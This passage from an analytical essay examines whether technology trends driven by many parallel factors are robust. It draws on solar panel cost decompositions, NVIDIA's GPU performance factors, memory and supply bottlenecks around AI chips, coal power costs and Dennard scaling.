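- All other materials, such as glass and silver paste, cost c.
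- Labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment cost p₀ per wafer in a factory of standard size K₀. Spreading this over a larger wafer area A makes it cheaper, and so does a larger factory, whose output is K modules a year. With b at 0.27, doubling the factory's output cuts these costs by 17%.

Efficiency and yield divide the whole cost, but every other factor affects only one of the three terms. The formula is a sum of products, so a factor's share of the cost decline depends on how large its term was at the time. Kavlak and colleagues calculate this share by multiplying the logarithm of the ratio by which each factor changed by a representative value of the costs it affects, which lies between their starting and ending values. The representative costs for 1980 to 2001 add up to $12.33 per watt. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, and ln(13/8) is 0.49, so efficiency accounts for about $6 of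 the $25 per watt decline.

Over the whole period, the cost fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars. That is a fall of 96%, or 97% according to MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power*. The last column below is a recalculation that gives equal weight to equal percentage falls:

| Factor | Change, 1980–2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Whole period, in dollars | Whole period, log share |
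|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 8% to 15.2% | 24% | 12% | 23% | 19% |
| Other materials | 7 times cheaper per area | 22% | 14% | 21% | 19% |
| Silicon price | $126 to $26 per kg | 18% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| Silicon used per area | 6 times less | 15% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Wafer area | 90 to 243 cm² | 11% | 16% | 11% | 13% |
| Factory size | 17,000 to 3.4 million modules a year | 8% | 36% | 11% | 19% |
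| Yield | 75% to 95% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Factory costs at standard size | rose, then fell | −5% | 4% | −4% | −1% |

The dollar shares mostly reflect the early years. By 2001 the cost had fallen by $25 of the eventual $28, but 40% of the decline on a logarithmic scale was still to come. Factory size therefore looks minor in dollars, but on a log scale it contributed as much as efficiency did.

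Six factors each accounted for more than 10% of the fall on either measure. The effective number of factors is about six over the whole period but closer to five within each of the two periods, because the leading factor changed from efficiency before 2001 to factory size afterwards.

That change makes solar a good test of the parallel-improvement argument. After 2001 efficiency rose more slowly, by 1.4% a year instead of 2.3%, yet the module cost fell faster, by 11% a year instead of 9%. The typical factory's size, measured in modules, grew less than fivefold in the 21 years to 2001 and 41-fold in the next eleven. This faster growth made up for the slowdown in efficiency, whereas no factor sped up enough to compensate when Moore's "cleverness" faded. Factories grew because demand did, not because having many factors guarantees that one will speed up when another slows. Kavlak and colleagues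 credit policies that enlarged the market with about 60% of the whole cost decline.

Jessika Trancik, who led the research, told MIT News that the results show the importance of having many "knobs" to turn. The article concludes that having more ways to cut costs makes them less likely to run out quickly. This is reasonable if the knobs have different limits, but the shares measure only how much each one has contributed so far. Once yield reaches 95%, for instance, raising it further can cut costs by at most another 5%, however much it contributed before.

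Kavlak and colleagues also suggest that the even spread may explain why costs fell so steadily. It can explain only part of this, because six equal and independent factors reduce fluctuations by a factor of about 2.4. The fall was also not especially steady. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the yearly change in solar panel costs varied by one and a half times its average, though some of that variation came from prices, which jumped during a silicon shortage between 2005 and 2008.

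The count also depends heavily on the cost model. In 2006, Gregory Nemet analysed almost the same years and attributed 46% of the fall to factory size, where Kavlak and colleagues find 8%. With one share at 46%, the effective number of factors stays below 4.7 however evenly the others divide the rest. Nemet assumed that all costs fall as factories grow, and left out materials other than silicon. Kavlak and colleagues let factory size affect only non-material costs. Both models fit the same history of falling costs, so the total alone is not enough to tell which count is right.

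The effective number of factors is much smaller when the fall in cost is sorted by the kind of activity behind it. Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59% of the fall to research and development, 22% to economies of scale, 7% to learning through routine production and the remaining 12% to other causes, which gives an effective number of 2.4. Efficiency, wafer area and silicon use are separate factors in the formula, but all three depended on research.

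### Eighty-one innovations behind the formula

There are far more inventions than factors. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, started from an existing formula for the cost of a complete home solar installation. The formula covers the module, the inverter that converts the current for household use, the mounting frame, the wiring and the permits. They searched the technical literature for innovations since 1970 that had changed any variable in the formula, and asked industry experts what they had missed. They traced each innovation through citations in papers and patents back to the industry that first used it commercially.

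The researchers found 81 innovations, about half of which affected the module. Many came from outside the solar industry, especially from semiconductors and electronics, but also from metallurgy and petroleum. For example, solar manufacturers adopted chipmakers' method of pulling large single crystals out of molten silicon. They also borrowed screen printing from makers of electronic circuits to lay thin strips of metal on the cell, but had to develop new silver pastes because most existing ones did not suit a silicon surface.

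This is good evidence for Keller's picture of many people working on different things, and it shows that a technology can draw on progress its own engineers did not make. But it is poor evidence for any particular number of innovations, because someone else could divide the same history into 40 or 4,000. Kavlak and colleagues warn that their list is incomplete and that its entries differ in importance. For instance, they count crystal pulling as one innovation, although it involved many successive improvements to the equipment and the method.

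A single large innovation can matter more than dozens of small ones. In the 1980s manufacturers began to cut silicon with wire saws, which are faster and waste less silicon than the older circular blades. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that if a typical manufacturer of 1980 had switched, it would have used 44% less silicon and produced 30% more modules, and the cost would have dropped from $29 to $24 per watt. This one innovation, out of about 40 in modules, would account for about 6% of the cost decline to 2012 on a logarithmic scale. The real saving came more slowly, because early wire saws broke more of the thinner wafers and used expensive supplies. The saw also changed two factors at once, so they did not improve independently.

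### A 5,000-fold gain in AI chips

AI chips have improved much faster than solar panels, and fewer factors drove the improvement. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. NVIDIA, the leading GPU maker, has published unusually detailed accounts of their progress through its chief scientist, Bill Dally.

Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, put the gain in the speed of a single chip at a thousandfold in ten years. The speed in question is for inference, which means running a trained model. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, an article on NVIDIA's own blog, credits IEEE Spectrum with first calling this trend "Huang's law", after the company's head, Jensen Huang. A year later Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the series to twelve years and 5,000-fold. It runs from the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations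 per second, to the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, explained the gain with the same five factors:

| Factor | Gain, 2012–2024 | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32-fold | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5-fold | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 3-fold | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2-fold | 8% |
| Chip area | 2-fold | 8% |
| All five together | 4,800-fold | 100% |

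The effective number of factors is 3.5. Designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years, according to Dally, so there may well be thousands of inventions behind these five factors.

**Number formats.** The K20X used 32-bit numbers because its designers had graphics and scientific computing in mind. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, so later chips added formats of 16, 8 and finally 4 bits. Shorter numbers save a great deal of energy in multiplication, because the circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving the length cuts the work to about a quarter. In figures that Dally quotes for an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and multiplying two 8-bit ones takes 0.2. The step from 8 to 4 bits brought a smaller gain, since the B200 is only twice as fast at 4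 bits as at 8.

**Complex instructions.** Before a chip can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. In Dally's example, this preparation takes about 30 picojoules, while one multiplication and one addition take 1.5. Working through 64 such pairs one at a time would use about 2,000 picojoules, almost all of it on preparation. In 2017 NVIDIA introduced an instruction that multiplies two small matrices (grids of numbers) and covers all 64 pairs at once. It uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for preparation, a 14-fold saving, which is close to the 12.5 in Dally's list. Preparation now adds only about 11%, so this factor can contribute little more.

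Dally estimated from performance per watt that moving from the 28-nanometre to the 4-nanometre manufacturing process contributed only a threefold gain. The names suggest a sevenfold reduction in size, but he noted that the spacing of the metal wiring had shrunk by a factor of slightly less than three.

**Sparsity.** Many of the weights in a neural network, the numbers it learns in training, are close to zero. Developers can set two of every four weights to zero and retrain the rest to compensate. The chip then skips the multiplications by zero, which doubles its speed, but only for models that developers have prepared this way.

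**Chip area.** The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, or dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can expose at once. Dally said that NVIDIA had "kind of cheated a little bit" by calling the pair one GPU, and that the real gain was 2,500-fold. What counts as one GPU is partly a naming choice. SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA would count each die as a GPU starting with the next generation, Rubin, but NVIDIA now sells Rubin with two dies to a GPU.

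The split probably understates manufacturing's contribution. NVIDIA (2024) lists 21 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres for its 2017 chip and 208 billion on about 1,600 for the B200, so density rose fivefold in seven years. Designers needed those transistors to build the matrix units and the circuits for short number formats. Performance per watt measures how much more efficient the transistors became, but not how many more fit in the same area. Without the increase in density, the circuits behind some of the gains that Dally lists under formats and instructions would not have fitted on the chip.

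### From Blackwell to Rubin

The mix of factors has already changed. Between the 2023 and 2024 versions of Dally's list, the total gain rose almost fivefold, as number formats doubled it, chip area doubled it again, and manufacturing added 20%. Complex instructions, which have a 30% share of the whole history, contributed nothing to this step. The effective number of factors for the step was 2.5.

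Blackwell Ultra, the successor to the B200, has the same number of transistors, the same two dies and essentially the same manufacturing process. According to Wccftech, its 4-bit speed without sparsity rose from 10,000 to 15,000 trillion operations per second, but its speed with sparsity stayed at 20,000. The chip therefore made no progress on Dally's measure, which includes sparsity. In exchange for the gain without sparsity, the chip draws 1,400 watts instead of 1,200, and its speed on 8-bit whole numbers fell from 4,500 to 300 trillion operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*.

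Rubin, which is now on sale, is a larger step. It performs 2.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as Blackwell with sparsity (50,000 trillion against 20,000 trillion) and 3.5 times as many without (35,000 trillion against 10,000 trillion). NVIDIA's own comparison suggests a fivefold gain because it compares Rubin's 50,000 trillion, which the company's specification sheet marks as a figure with sparsity, with Blackwell's 10,000 trillion without it. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell but uses the same 4-bit format, so smaller number formats, the factor that contributed most between 2012 and 2024, contributed nothing here.

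### The same chips by other measures

The vertical axis of Dally's chart carries the label "Int 8 TOPS", meaning trillions of operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers. In fact the first point counts 32-bit operations and the last counts 4-bit ones. Holding the format fixed gives a much slower trend:

| What is counted | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in the fastest format | 5,000-fold | 2012–2024 | 12 months |
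| The same, per watt | 1,250-fold | 2012–2024 | 14 months |
| 16-bit matrix operations | 32-fold | 2017–2026 | 22 months |
| 32-bit matrix operations, emulated | 58-fold | 2012–2024 | 25 months |
| Ordinary 32-bit operations | 20-fold | 2012–2024 | 33 months |

Ordinary 32-bit speed per die has hardly changed in four years. NVIDIA gives 67 trillion operations per second for Hopper, the single-die generation of 2022, and 130 trillion for Rubin, which has two dies. The trend would even have reversed if one took the label on Dally's chart literally and counted only 8-bit whole-number operations. Wccftech lists Rubin at 250 trillion of these per second, an eighteenth of the B200's speed. In both cases, the cause was that NVIDIA's designers gave the space to formats that AI developers use more, not that they had run into a limit.

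These choices also show that the factors are not independent. Without formats and sparsity, Dally's remaining factors multiply to 75 (12.5 × 3 × 2), but ordinary 32-bit speed rose only 20-fold. Most of the benefit of complex instructions went to the short formats. Programmers can recover some of it by emulation, in which the chip combines several less precise calculations into an accurate result. That brings the 32-bit gain to 58-fold, but only for matrix multiplication. Even if the 75-fold figure were right, the effective number of factors would be 2.3, since complex instructions would supply well over half of the growth.

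Dally's list of factors also leaves out the rise in power use. If speed rose 5,000-fold and performance per watt rose 1,250-fold, each GPU uses about four times as much power as in 2012. Having two dies accounts for a doubling, and each die also draws about twice as much power. The other four factors, which Dally explains mainly by the energy they save, multiply to 2,400, almost double the efficiency gain he reports. At least one of them must be too large, and rising power use made up the difference.

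Progress per dollar depends on prices, which Dally's figures leave out. The research group Epoch AI found that the speed of GPUs per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, close to the trend for ordinary 32-bit operations. Measures closer to what customers buy can also improve faster than raw speed. NVIDIA says that Rubin produces text from one large model at a tenth of Blackwell's cost, although its peak speed is at most 3.5 times higher. That is a seller's estimate for a favourable kind of work, and it includes gains from memory, software and the links between chips. Dally reported that better software alone made the Hopper chip 2.5 to 3 times faster in the six months after its first benchmark results.

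### Does a shorter number count as progress?

Shorter number formats supplied 41% of the 5,000-fold gain, so it matters whether they made the chips better or only changed what NVIDIA counts. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and an operation on it does less than an operation on a 32-bit number. Solar panels do not have this problem because their output is measured in watts, a unit that did not change between 1980 and 2012.

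The real gain from the number formats depends on how many operations a task requires in each. If a model in 4-bit arithmetic needs q times as many operations as in 32-bit arithmetic to give equally good answers, the real gain is 32/q. The full 32-fold gain is real if q is 1, and none of it is if q is 32.

For running neural networks, q seems to be much closer to 1. Dally reports that an experimental NVIDIA chip ran BERT, a language model from 2018, in 4-bit arithmetic with negligible loss of accuracy. BERT is small by current standards, and NVIDIA has an interest in the result. But developers would have little reason to use the short formats if doing so required many more operations.

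Getting to 4 bits also took inventions, because simple rounding works badly. Engineers used to stretch the 16 available values to cover the largest weight in a whole layer of the network, which left only a few values for the small weights that make up most of the layer. Dally describes two remedies. The first caps the rare large weights at a chosen maximum, which makes them less accurate but allows finer steps for all the others. With the best cap, 4 bits are almost as accurate as 6. The second gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale. Storing that scale takes 8 bits, or half a bit per number, so NVIDIA's 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits per number.

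The short formats are of little use for other work. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and NVIDIA's figures for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic are 34 trillion operations per second for Hopper, 40 trillion for Blackwell and 33 trillion for Rubin. The company argues that memory limits such programs more than arithmetic does, and projects that they will run faster on Rubin. But someone who used the 5,000-fold trend to forecast how fast climate models will run would be badly wrong, even if the trend continued exactly.

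An AI forecaster should therefore count the gain from smaller number formats as real but not assume it will repeat. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings in twelve years, and three more would leave half a bit per number. Dally does not think even one bit is a strict limit, because data compression can store some symbols in less than a bit. He still expects "a bunch of doublings" from chip design as a whole. But he also told the audience in Singapore that the step from 32 to 16 bits had been really easy and that whatever follows 4 bits will be harder.

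## When the parts add instead of multiplying: bottlenecks

Dally's five-factor product describes only how fast a chip calculates. To answer a question, a computer also has to fetch data from memory and pass results between chips, and the times for these steps add up. Costs usually add up too. The parallel-improvement argument assumes that the metric is a product, but in a sum, a part that does not improve takes up a growing share of the total as the others improve.

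### How one fixed part stops a falling total

Suppose that one part makes up 80% of a product's cost and gets 30% cheaper every year, while the other 20% never changes. As a share of the starting cost, the total after t years is

C(t) = 0.8 × 0.7^t + 0.2.

| Year | Improving part | Fixed part | Total | Fall over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 24% |
| 2 | 39 | 20 | 59 | 20% |
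| 5 | 13 | 20 | 33 | 12% |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 22 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 20 | 20.1 | 0.1% |

The total can never fall below a fifth of its starting value, even though the improving part keeps getting cheaper at the same rate. Extrapolating the first year's fall of 24% gives a price that is about 2% too low after two years. After ten years, it gives 6% of the original price, when the actual price would be 22%.

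The percentage by which a total falls in a year is an average of the falls in its parts, weighted by their current shares w of the cost:

g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ.

When factors multiply, their growth rates add, so if one factor stalls, the product loses only that factor's contribution. The growth rate of a sum, g, is instead an average of its parts' rates, weighted by each part's share of the total. The part that improves least becomes a larger share, so g drifts towards that part's rate. A sum can keep falling exponentially only if all its large parts fall at similar rates. Solar modules came close to this, because silicon, other material and factory costs all fell greatly.

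For running time, the same arithmetic goes by the name of Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the steps a program must do one after another limit the benefit of extra processors. If a step takes up a share p of the running time and engineers make it s times faster, the whole task becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p at 80%, a tenfold improvement in that step speeds up the task 3.6 times and a hundredfold improvement 4.8 times. Even an infinite improvement gives only a factor of five. The law holds the task fixed, though. If people respond to a faster step by giving the computer more of that kind of work, p rises and so does the ceiling.

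### A model of linked components

Real components are rarely as simple as one that improves and one that doesn't. Engineers often can't change a part without changing others that have to fit it, and McNerney and colleagues built their model around this difficulty. A technology in the model has n components, whose costs add up to the total. Each component affects d components, counting itself. Innovation is a long series of attempts:

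1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster of components that it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if they add up to less than the cluster's old cost, and otherwise discard them.

A single component shows why progress slows. Suppose its cost starts at 1, and each attempt draws a new cost uniformly at random between 0 and 1, which is kept only if it is lower. When the current cost is c, an attempt succeeds with probability c. A success halves the cost on average, and halving the cost doubles the expected number of attempts needed for the next success. The average cost after t attempts is exactly 1/(1 + t), so it falls to a tenth after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99.

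Two things can make improvement harder than this. Cheap versions may be rarer, which the model expresses by making the chance of drawing a cost below c proportional to c^γ. If γ is 2, halving the target makes a hit four times as rare. The other difficulty is the size of the cluster. All d new costs have to be low at the same time, so the chance of success is proportional to c^(γd). Working through the average gain per attempt gives

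c ∝ t^(−1/(γd)).

Each doubling of the number of attempts halves the cost when γd is 1, and reduces it to 79% of its previous value when γd is 3, close to the 80% typical of real experience curves. As with those curves, cost falls exponentially over time if the number of attempts grows exponentially.

The number of components does not appear in the exponent. If a technology has ten times as many components, engineers need ten times as many attempts to try each cluster as often. That delays progress by a constant factor, but each further doubling of attempts still cuts the cost by the same percentage.

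If some components affect more parts than others, McNerney and colleagues replace d with d*, the design complexity. A component can get cheaper whenever an attempt changes a cluster that includes it, and the smallest such cluster offers the best odds of improvement. d* is the size of that smallest cluster for the component where it is largest, because the component with the worst odds sets the long-run pace. Suppose γ is 1, most components belong to a cluster of two, and one belongs only to a cluster of four. A ten-thousandfold increase in attempts makes the easy components 100 times cheaper and the hard one 10 times cheaper, so the hard one eventually accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost.

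That component also explains the long stalls in their simulations. Successful redesigns of its cluster are rare, but each one brings a large gain. With γ at 1, the four new costs in a successful draw each average a fifth of the cluster's old total. If the hard component accounted for almost all of that total, its cost falls by about 80% in a single step. The other three components become more expensive, but they also belong to smaller clusters, so their costs soon fall again. The wait for the next success is then much longer, because cutting the cost to a fifth makes success 5⁴, or 625, times as rare.

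So a trend with more parts is not necessarily safer. In the model, extra components don't speed up long-run improvement, and extra links between them slow it down. An extra component can also be a bottleneck. If each component independently has a 5% chance of being very hard to improve, a design with ten components has a 40% chance of containing at least one that is, and a design with fifty has a 92% chance. Having many parts does make progress steadier if they are all about equally hard to improve, but counting the parts does not show whether they are.

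McNerney and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the model as a description of engineering. Its designers try changes at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, and the links between components never change. They suggest testing the formula by comparing the design complexity of real technologies with their rates of improvement, but γ is hard to measure separately, and the paper checks the formula only against simulations. The model is also too optimistic in letting the cost of every component eventually fall almost to zero, because some real costs have a floor.

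### Coal-fired electricity and the price of coal

Fuel is such a cost for coal power. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 as a sum of three parts: fuel, the capital cost of the plant, and operation and maintenance. The fuel part is the price of coal, including transport, divided by the energy in the coal and by the plant's efficiency.

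Between 1902 and 1970, the total cost of coal-fired electricity fell by 90%, from about 30 cents to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2006 money. Efficiency accounted for 55% of the fall. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, and by the 1960s the average was about 33%. Plants also ran more of the time, and construction costs fell by a factor of 5.4. Fuel and capital costs fell at similar rates, so their sum behaved much like the cost of a single improving technology.

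Then efficiency stopped rising in the United States. Boilers and turbines already wasted little, and hotter or higher-pressure steam would have required more expensive plants for a small gain. After that, the fuel part of the cost depended mostly on the price of coal, which had gone up and down for 130 years without any trend. McNerney and colleagues could not distinguish it statistically from a random walk, in which each year's price is the previous year's plus a random change. They argue that a traded commodity should behave this way, because buyers who could foresee a long rise or decline would trade on it until the price no longer moved predictably. They conclude that coal prices put a "fluctuating floor" under the cost of coal-fired electricity.

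Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of the total cost, so electricity would still cost 40% as much even if plants and their staff were free. Raising efficiency from 33% to 43% would lower that floor to 31%. Together, the two changes would give a bit more than a threefold gain, compared with the tenfold gain before 1970.

The floor is a forecast, and it did not stop the decline in costs. Costs rose 57% between 1970 and 2006, mostly because of construction, which became more expensive partly because new laws required plants to control pollution. Coal prices alone raised the cost of generation by 64% between 1968 and 1978, but by 2006 coal was slightly cheaper than in 1970. A part of a sum can stop improving and even get worse, and an extrapolation of the years before 1970 would have missed both.

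### Arithmetic has outrun memory

In computing, the slow part is often memory. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the peak arithmetic speed of server chips tripled every two years over twenty years. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its main memory, grew only 1.6-fold every two years, and the bandwidth of the links between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over the full period, arithmetic speed grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth about 100-fold and link bandwidth about 30-fold. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that 64-bit arithmetic speed on NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

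How much this matters depends on the work. A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the user's text all at once, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. It then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again. With 16-bit weights and a single user, it does one multiplication and one addition for every two bytes it reads, or about one operation per byte. The chips can do far more than that, as figures from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) show:

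| GPU | 16-bit operations per second | Bytes read per second | Possible operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 trillion | 3.35 trillion | 296 |
| H200 | 990 trillion | 4.8 trillion | 206 |
| B100 | 1,800 trillion | 8 trillion | 225 |

When an H100 generates an answer for one user, more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle. The chip reads from memory and calculates at the same time, so the slower activity determines how long each token takes. Speeding up the other saves no time, whereas under Amdahl's law any improvement helps at least a little. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a mathematical model of AI hardware, gives an example for a small language model with one user, in which 10% more arithmetic speed saves no time and 10% more memory bandwidth saves 8.8%. If reading took all the time, the saving would be 9.1%, so reading must take about 97% of the time.

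Ma and Patterson expect the gap between arithmetic and memory to keep growing. Recent NVIDIA chips don't fit that forecast very well. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and from the H100 to the B100, bandwidth grew 2.4-fold while 16-bit arithmetic grew only 1.8-fold. Memory looks worse when each chip is measured in its fastest format, because the B200 has the same bandwidth as the B100 but does five times as many operations per second as the H100. However, the B200's fastest format uses 4-bit numbers, which also take up less memory. Even with the extra half bit each number needs for its scale, the B200 reads about 4.2 times as many numbers per second as the H100 does in its 8-bit format. Most of the gap between the growth in arithmetic and the growth in bandwidth therefore disappears when one counts numbers instead of bytes, because shorter formats relieved the memory bottleneck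 as well as speeding up the arithmetic.

### Can engineers design around the bottleneck?

Defenders of the parallel-improvement argument can reply that engineers notice bottlenecks and work on them. One part of the sum stays fixed only if people keep improving the other parts instead, or if nobody can change how much the task depends on the slow part. Computer designers have tried at least three ways to solve the memory problem, with differing results.

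**Caches.** A cache is a small, fast memory on the processor that holds copies of recently used data. It reduces how often the processor has to wait for main memory, without making main memory faster. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) describes how processor designers have relied on caches since the 1980s and added more levels over time. Gholami and colleagues retell an example from a 1995 paper by William Wulf and Sally McKee, who coined the term "memory wall". If the cache supplies 80% of the data, main memory determines the speed once a fetch takes more than five clock cycles. By the same reasoning, the cache would have to supply 99.75% of the data to prevent this with the 400-cycle wait in Keller's example.

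Caches can come close to such figures when a program uses the same data repeatedly. A language model writing for one user uses each of its billions of weights once per token, so a cache helps only if the whole model fits inside it. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to make whole models fit by filling very large chips with the fast memory used for caches. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon became too large for these chips, and that both companies later had to add ordinary external memory.

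**Stacked memory.** AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed right beside the processor and linked to it by a thousand or more connections. The bandwidth of one stack rose from 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026, or 24% a year. That is no faster than the long-run trend Gholami and colleagues found for memory, so designers have also put more stacks around each processor, with eight on Blackwell compared with five on Hopper.

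This worked, but it moved part of the problem from speed to cost. Taller stacks are harder to make, and Ma and Patterson find that HBM became 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, while an ordinary type of memory had become 46% cheaper since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of what AI chip designers spend on components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The processor silicon, where most of Dally's factors apply, accounted for only about 13%. If it had been free, the components would still have cost 87% as much. (Part of the rise in memory's share was deliberate, since Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM and the H200 only 141.)

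**Batching.** The third remedy changes the task. If a chip serves B users together, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. It must still read each user's own context, the stored results of the conversation so far. With W bytes of weights and K bytes of context per user, the reading per token is

W/B + K.

The amount of memory read per token is another sum with a fixed part. If a model has 140 gigabytes of weights and each conversation needs 2 gigabytes of context, the chip reads 142 gigabytes per token for one user, 16 for ten users and 4 for seventy. With more than seventy users, most of the reading is context, and adding users can't bring the total below 2 gigabytes per token. Longer conversations raise that minimum. Batching also makes each user wait longer. With seventy users, the chip reads 280 gigabytes before each of them gets the next token, about twice as much as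 for one user, so the wait is about twice as long.

Researchers can also save scarce memory by doing more arithmetic, which is plentiful. For instance, developers training a model can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Gholami and colleagues say this cuts memory use up to fivefold and requires 20% more arithmetic. Ma and Patterson say that language models that produce a whole passage at once and then refine it, instead of writing token by token, would mainly need more arithmetic.

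Together, these efforts have recently more than kept pace with arithmetic. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the combined capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold on this index in the year to mid-2026, while their 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. If memory and links had lagged, the index would have grown more slowly than arithmetic.

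The index estimates how much hardware should be able to do of one kind of work, running AI agents with very long contexts. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, NVIDIA's GB300 produced about half the predicted output, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The same article reports that a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, but that Rubin, the next step, should have only 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. Engineers can remove a large inefficiency only once, and removing it exposes the next one. For example, *LIMINAL* (2025), which presents another mathematical model, finds that 64 to 128 chips working together can take full advantage of faster memory only if they exchange results in less than a microsecond.

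The reply is right that a bottleneck seldom stays where it is, and treating today's slow part as permanent repeats the mistake of the lithography experts of 1977. But redesign is not automatic, and the underlying memory technology is improving more slowly than it used to. The capacity of a single memory die used to quadruple every three to six years. Ma and Patterson expect the latest fourfold gain, counted from 2014, to take more than ten years.

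### The shortages of 2026

Bottlenecks also limit how many chips companies can make and install. A data centre needs processors, memory, packaging (joining the processor and its memory stacks into one unit) and electrical equipment in roughly fixed proportions. The scarcest of these determines how much computing power a company can add, and a surplus of the others doesn't help until the shortage ends.

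In 2026 several inputs to data centres were scarce at once. The International Energy Agency (IEA) wrote in its November outlook that shortages "particularly affect the supply of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). The agency expects the shortages to last for some years, and they reduce its projection of data centres' electricity use. Delays in connecting to the grid add to the problem. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* gives waiting times of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines.

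The memory shortage follows partly from the success of stacked memory (HBM). Making one bit of HBM uses the capacity that could make about three bits of ordinary memory (Sharma, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*, 2026). Epoch AI found that AI chips took more than 90% of all HBM in 2025, so their designers can get more only if manufacturers produce more, which leaves less memory for phones and laptops. Samsung expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and continue into 2028. One of its executives said that coming generations of HBM need larger dies and more metal layers, which will restrict supply further (CNews, *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет*, 2026). The contract price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026 (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*,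 2026).

A total cost can therefore rise even when most of its parts get cheaper. If memory makes up 63% of the cost of a chip's components and its price doubles, the total rises by 52% even if everything else gets 30% cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar was still growing by about 49% a year until the end of 2025, but that estimate counts only arithmetic performance and ends before the steepest price rises.

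High prices can ease these shortages by giving manufacturers a reason to build more factories, whereas greater demand for coal does not make a coal plant's fuel steadily cheaper. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* suggests that investment in relieving the bottlenecks could push data centres' electricity demand above its central projection after 2030. Even with the shortages, the agency's November outlook projects that this demand will roughly double between 2025 and 2030, to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year.

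## When the factors share a cause: physics, money and research effort

Memory, packaging and power equipment all ran short in 2026, largely because the AI boom strained the supply of all three. Technical factors can also reach their limits together, because several of them may depend on the same physical quantity, stream of revenue or pool of engineers. The parallel-improvement argument assumes that factors reach their limits at different times, so a forecaster who applies it to factors with a shared cause will underestimate the risk that the trend slows.

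### Dennard scaling: three gains from one change

For about thirty years, a single change, making transistors smaller, gave chipmakers denser, faster and more economical circuits. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out how to do this in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). Engineers divide the voltages and every length in a MOS transistor, including the thickness of the insulating layer, by a factor κ, and multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same, so the small transistor behaves like the large one.

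| Quantity | Changes by a factor of | If κ is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths, voltage and current | 1/κ | a fifth |
| Circuits per unit of area | κ² | 25 times as many |
| Delay of each circuit | 1/κ | a fifth |
| Power used by each circuit | 1/κ² | a twenty-fifth |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | unchanged |

Dennard and colleagues built transistors with channels about 5 micrometres and 1 micrometre long. After they rescaled voltage and current by a factor of five, the two sets of measurements nearly matched.

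When κ is 5, a chip of the same size holds 25 times as many circuits, each five times faster, so it can do κ³, or 125, times as much work per second with the same power. In 1995 Moore called this an exception to Murphy's law, because "everything gets better simultaneously". Both the density and the speed came from shrinking, though a list of factors would show them as separate contributions, with log shares of two-thirds and one-third.

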